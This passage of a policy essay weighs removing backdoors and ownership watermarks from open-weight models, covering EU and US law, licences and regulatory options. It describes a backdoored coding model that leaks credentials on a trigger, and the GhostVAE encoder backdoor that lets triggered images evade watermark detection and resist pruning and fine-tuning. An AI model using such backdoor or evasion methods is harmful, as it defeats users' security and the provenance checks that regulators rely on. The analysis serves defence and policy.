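Removing a backdoor makes the user safer, which can matter a lot because backdoors are cheap to plant. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes a demonstration in which ProjectDiscovery researchers hid a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. Inside a coding tool, the model leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

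The user pays for the removal and has to accept any loss of accuracy. Removal may also make the model less safe. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, summarised by Markovic, that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections even if it still does its tasks as well as before. Fine-tuning and merging are also ways to remove backdoors, so a cleaned model may answer harmful requests more often.

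The owner loses proof that the model is theirs. This matters most when a thief offers the model only through an online service, because the owner can't compare the weights.

Backdoor removal also affects people who are not party to any agreement about the model. Pedestrians are safer if somebody removes a backdoor from a car's vision system. But if the removal also erases a canary, a hospital may choose a model for a high test score that the model got by memorising the test. Someone who stole a model also benefits if removal erases its watermark, but that benefit should not count in favour of removal.

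### The user's choice in numbers

A small calculation shows how the user's decision can differ from the one the user and owner would make together. All the figures are illustrative assumptions.

A company licenses a model and thinks there is a probability $p$ that it contains a malicious backdoor. The backdoor would cost the company $H$ = €2 million. Cleaning removes a share $r$ = 80% of that risk and costs $c$ = €10,000 in work and lost accuracy. The company is better off cleaning if $rpH>c$, which means

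$$p>\frac{c}{rH}=\frac{10{,}000}{0.8\times 2{,}000{,}000}=0.625\%.$$

Now add the owner. Suppose there is a 3% chance that this copy later leaks and the owner needs the watermark to recover €1 million. Destroying the watermark then costs the owner $L$ = €30,000 on average. If the two parties shared all gains and losses, they would clean only if

$$p>\frac{c+L}{rH}=\frac{40{,}000}{1{,}600{,}000}=2.5\%.$$

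At $p=1\%$, cleaning saves the company €16,000 and costs it €10,000, so it cleans and is €6,000 better off. The owner is €30,000 worse off, so together they lose €24,000. If the owner had 1,000 such customers, with $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 5%, 875 would clean their copies, but only 500 would do so if they decided jointly with the owner.

The conclusion can reverse when the backdoor would also hurt outsiders. If it would cost them $E$, the threshold that takes everybody into account is

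$$p>\frac{c+L}{r(H+E)}.$$

This threshold is lower than the company's own when $E/H>L/c$. Here $L/c=3$, so if outsiders stood to lose more than €6 million, the company would clean too rarely, even though it ignores the owner's loss. An image classifier that sorts holiday photographs and one that reads road signs may therefore need opposite rules.

The conflict between owner and customer also shrinks if they can bargain. If the owner can re-mark the cleaned model for €2,000, that cost replaces the €30,000 loss, and the joint threshold drops to 0.75%, close to the one the company would choose alone. However, re-marking is practical only for licensed customers.

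### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a duty to remove backdoors. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect and resolve attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). A malicious backdoor in a downloaded base model fits the description of model poisoning well.

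The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Thorough cleaning might count as such a change, which would give operators of older systems a reason to avoid it.

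Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines a separate provision, Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

An ownership watermark is probably not "poisoning" in the sense of Article 15, because its owner isn't attacking anything. But a trigger that changes what a high-risk system does is a weakness, whoever planted it, and a stranger who learned the trigger would be an unauthorised third party. The article neither requires the removal of such a watermark nor exempts it from removal.

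The Act does require marks on a model's output. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that it can be detected as artificial. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A secret trigger that identifies the model's owner would not satisfy this duty, because ordinary output would carry no mark.

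The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, and the European Commission has assessed it as adequate. Signatories mark most content with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. They also promise not to intentionally remove existing metadata marks and to forbid their customers from doing so, except for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. For open-source models, a note in the documentation is enough. Signatories may not sell or promote tools meant to circumvent the marks.

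Earlier versions of the code were stricter. JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* describes a recommendation that terms of service forbid removing watermarks, whereas the final prohibition mentions only metadata. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content* notes that companies supplying only a model can now choose whether to join, a significant change from the first draft.

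In *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, Hale (2026) reports research suggesting that watermarking a language model's output can change how the model behaves and make it less secure.

None of these EU provisions mentions ownership triggers, protects them from a user who cleans the model, or specifies what an owner must disclose.

### Whether US copyright law protects the mark

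US copyright law prohibits breaking digital locks and stripping rights information. An owner might try to use either prohibition against someone who removed a watermark.

Section 1201 of U.S. copyright law, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes removing or impairing the measure, as backdoor removal may do to a watermark, but an ordinary ownership watermark does not control access. A measure controls access only if, in normal operation, people need information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to get at the work, and anybody with the weights can run a watermarked model without knowing the trigger.

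A second part of section 1201 restricts tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's rights. Such a measure must prevent or limit others' use of those rights. A watermark helps to prove copying afterwards but does not prevent it.

Encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware are much closer to what Congress meant section 1201 to cover. A model that gives its true predictions only to users with a secret key may be too. But section 1201 has an exception for good-faith work to find or correct a security flaw, if the computer's owner or operator permits it. A customer that runs the model on its own machines could give itself that permission. It is unclear whether this would cover editing a supplier's weights, and the exception doesn't excuse copyright infringement.

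Section 1202 deals with "copyright management information", such as the name of a work's owner or the terms for using it. It forbids people to remove that information intentionally if they know, or in a civil case have reason to know, that removal will help or conceal infringement. A payload that names the owner might qualify as such information more easily than a made-up word. But the section covers information conveyed with copies of a work, and it is hard to argue that a secret answer has been conveyed to somebody who can't trigger it.

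A defender who cleans a model for safety, without knowing of any watermark, would in any case lack the intent that section 1202 requires, while a thief who cleans a stolen copy to hide its origin would have it. The section therefore distinguishes between two people who run the same procedure on the same weights, which no removal tool can do.

All of this depends on the weights being copyrightable, and they may not be. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that model weights are largely not copyrightable. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that weights fall outside copyright's rules on derivative works because they are functional, not expressive. If that is right, neither section protects an ownership watermark in the weights. The owner might still sue over a leak for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets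 and use the watermark as evidence, but would have no right to keep the watermark in place on those grounds.

### What the licences allow

The main open-weight licences let users change the weights. Apache 2.0, which covers Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, allows modification for any purpose. People who distribute a modified version must keep the existing copyright and attribution notices and state that they changed the files. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also allows modification, but requires distributors to display "Built with Llama" and to begin the names of derived models with "Llama". The MIT licence requires only that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text.

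These terms protect visible credit. None of the three licences mentions a hidden trigger, and a secret watermark is hardly a "notice", since it is meant to be unreadable to others. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures. That might cover a planted refusal, but not a trigger whose only purpose is to identify Meta.

An owner could write a licence clause against removing watermarks, but it is doubtful that the clause would be enforceable. Henderson and Lemley found that model makers had suspended some accounts, but none had tried to enforce its terms through damages or an injunction. A clause would also bind only people who accepted the licence, not someone who found a leaked copy on a file-sharing site.

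### When the owner needs cleaning too

So far, the owner has been the one who loses from cleaning. A study from August 2026 describes a case in which the maker of a marked image service would want cleaning as much as any user would.

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, studied output watermarks in image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. The watermark is a pattern in the starting noise. To check a picture, the detector uses a network called an encoder to convert it back into the generator's internal numbers, then runs the steps in reverse to estimate the starting noise. If the pattern is there, the picture came from the marked generator.

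The GhostVAE attack corrupts the encoder rather than the watermark. A malicious supplier designs a faint pattern that can be added to any finished picture, and trains the encoder to reverse the signs of its output numbers when a picture contains that pattern and to behave normally otherwise. When the pattern is present, the detector reconstructs the wrong noise and finds no watermark. The supplier passes every routine inspection and gives the pattern to chosen users.

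Across three generators and three watermarking schemes, pictures with the trigger evaded detection 94.6% of the time on average, while the detector still recognised 94.4% of watermarked pictures without it. In one test, adding the trigger pattern let 31.6% of pictures evade detection with a normal encoder and all of them with the backdoored one. Adding the pattern takes a tiny fraction of a second, compared with nearly three minutes for one of the usual ways to remove a watermark from a picture.

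A company that builds its service on somebody else's encoder and must meet the EU's marking duty therefore has a strong reason to remove such a backdoor, but the usual tools failed to remove it. Pruning damaged watermark detection before it weakened the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning had little effect. I-BAU, a stronger retraining method, ruined watermark detection but left the backdoor working. A detector trained on examples of clean and backdoored encoders classified all 20 backdoored encoders as clean.

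Replacing the encoder worked better than cleaning it. When Liu and colleagues checked pictures from one generator with a different encoder of the same design, evasion fell to 30–35%, and the detector still found the watermark in at least 94% of ordinary marked pictures. A trigger designed to carry over to other encoders raised evasion to 55–62%.

The study suggests that trusted third parties train the encoders and that regulators use hashes to check that nobody has swapped them. A hash would catch a substitution but not a backdoor that was in the approved encoder from the start. The study is about output watermarks, and removing a backdoor could still erase an ownership trigger in the same model. But its findings imply that a blanket rule against altering a supplier's weights could protect an attack on the watermarks the law requires.

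### Protecting marks from removal

A legislature could make it unlawful to remove an ownership watermark. Owners have a good argument for this, because many marks don't survive deliberate removal. A law would still deter thieves after the technology had failed, especially companies that can least afford a lawsuit. The EU's code already has a limited rule of this kind for metadata. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for the code to be stricter about open-weight models and about keeping records of origin intact.

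A lawful user usually can't tell whether a model contains a watermark. If the law banned all watermark removal, ordinary fine-tuning could be illegal, since it sometimes erases watermarks by accident. Suppliers could also use the ban to protect a malicious backdoor by calling it a watermark.

Banning the tools instead would be no better. Section 1201 bans tools "primarily designed" for circumvention. A similar rule here would probably ban *MEraser* but allow Locphylax, although a thief could use either. It would also restrict the researchers who find out which watermarks are worth using.

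An intent test like the one in section 1202 avoids most of these problems. It would punish only people who remove a mark to hide where a model came from. Thieves will say they were cleaning the model for safety, but a court could look at what else they did, such as renaming the model, deleting its licence or lying about who trained it.

### Protecting the right to clean

The opposite rule would give every lawful user a right to clean a model, whatever the licence says. The user suffers if a backdoor is triggered, and often can't find out whether there is one. From December 2027 some users will also have a legal duty to deal with poisoned models, and it would be strange if a private contract could stop them. Henderson and Lemley argue more generally that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research, and that legislation rather than companies should separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

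Owners can reply that such a right would give thieves a ready excuse and make companies less willing to publish weights. The public could object too, because anyone allowed to remove any planted behaviour would also be allowed to remove a planted refusal, which could leave a model that helps with harmful requests. Henderson and Lemley concede that makers already have few tools against misuse if their terms can't be enforced.

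Both objections are weaker if the right comes with conditions. It could apply only to people who obtained the model lawfully, and only to cleaning, so that a user who sells the cleaned model must still say which model it came from. The user could also have to keep a copy of the original weights, which takes little more than disk space. Thieves would not keep a copy, but the right would not cover them anyway. The owner could use the copy to verify the watermark in a later dispute, and test authors could query it for canaries, which would preserve evidence of contamination that cleaning might destroy.

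### Telling users about marks

Policymakers could require suppliers to tell customers when a model contains an ownership watermark. A customer could then consent to it, refuse it or ask for a lower price. Section 1201 of US copyright law is a loose precedent. It lets people disable a digital lock that collects personal information about them, but only if the supplier gave no conspicuous notice and no way to prevent the collection. A rule for watermarks could similarly deny legal protection to any mark that the owner didn't disclose.

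If the supplier published the triggers, customers could test exactly what each one does, but thieves would benefit even more. Someone who knows a trigger can train the model to give an ordinary answer to it, which is far easier than removing an unknown trigger. A thief who runs the model as an online service wouldn't even have to retrain it, because a filter could catch the published triggers. Publication would also let anyone set off the behaviour.

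Publishing only the planted answer is safer, but it still helps a thief, who can delete the published word, such as "velmorin", from every reply. A useful notice could instead state that the model contains ten triggers, that each produces one short harmless word, and that none changes how the model handles any other request. The customer could then hold the supplier to those claims. A thief would learn very little, since a sensible thief assumes that a stolen model has a watermark anyway.

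A dishonest supplier can still leave a trigger out of the notice, and every licence may soon include the same vague sentence that nobody reads. But of the five options, this one burdens honest owners the least, and the other rules work better once it is in place.

### Lodging triggers with a third party

An owner could deposit a watermark's triggers and answers with a neutral registry. The registry would record the date, test each trigger and tell customers whether the declared behaviour is harmless. If the owner later accused somebody of theft, the registry could test the suspect model, so the owner would not have to reveal the triggers in court. It could also restore the watermark after a customer cleaned the model.

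A registry lets the owner keep the triggers secret from customers, who no longer have to rely on the owner's description of them. But customers must trust the registry to test the triggers properly, and the owner must trust that no employee will sell them. A registry that held the triggers for hundreds of models would also be a very attractive target, because a single break-in could expose them all.

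Splitting the deposit would reduce that risk. Suppose an owner has ten Chain & Hash triggers and gives five to each of two registries. If one leaks, a thief can erase five marks, and the owner still has the other five. An unrelated model matches each of them with a probability of at most one in a thousand, so the chance of two or more accidental matches is

$$1-0.999^{5}-5(0.001)(0.999)^{4}\approx 1.0\times10^{-5},$$

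or about one in 100,000. That is still good evidence against a single suspect.

Neither a registry nor the customer could certify that the deposited list is complete. A paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA makes a related point about testing, according to Markovic. It advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a cryptographic signature, because tests show how a model behaves and not what it is. It also recommends recording an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. Checking a signature requires no secrets, so a registry for signed model files would be easier to run than one for triggers.

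### Barring behavioural marks from safety-critical uses

The last option is to ban ownership triggers in systems where a wrong output could injure someone. For a car, a medical device or a power station, the calculation above tends to favour cleaning, because outsiders could lose far more than the owner. The ban could apply to the systems on the EU's existing high-risk list. Owners would also lose less here than elsewhere, since they usually know who these customers are and can rely on contracts, signed files and comparisons of weights.

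A ban would be hard to apply to general-purpose models, however. The maker marks the model long before anybody decides to put it in a medical device, and may never learn of that use. Applying the ban to the maker would in effect forbid ownership triggers in every model that might end up in a safety-critical product, while applying it to the device company would require that company to find a mark designed to stay hidden. Attackers would ignore the ban, so the company would still need to guard against malicious backdoors.

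A more practical rule would divide the duty between the model's maker and the company building the device. The maker would have to disclose that a model contains a watermark and supply an unmarked version for safety-critical work, under contract and with a signature. The device company would have to use that version and could clean it as thoroughly as it liked. The model's owner would give up the watermark as evidence, but only for copies held by a few identified customers.
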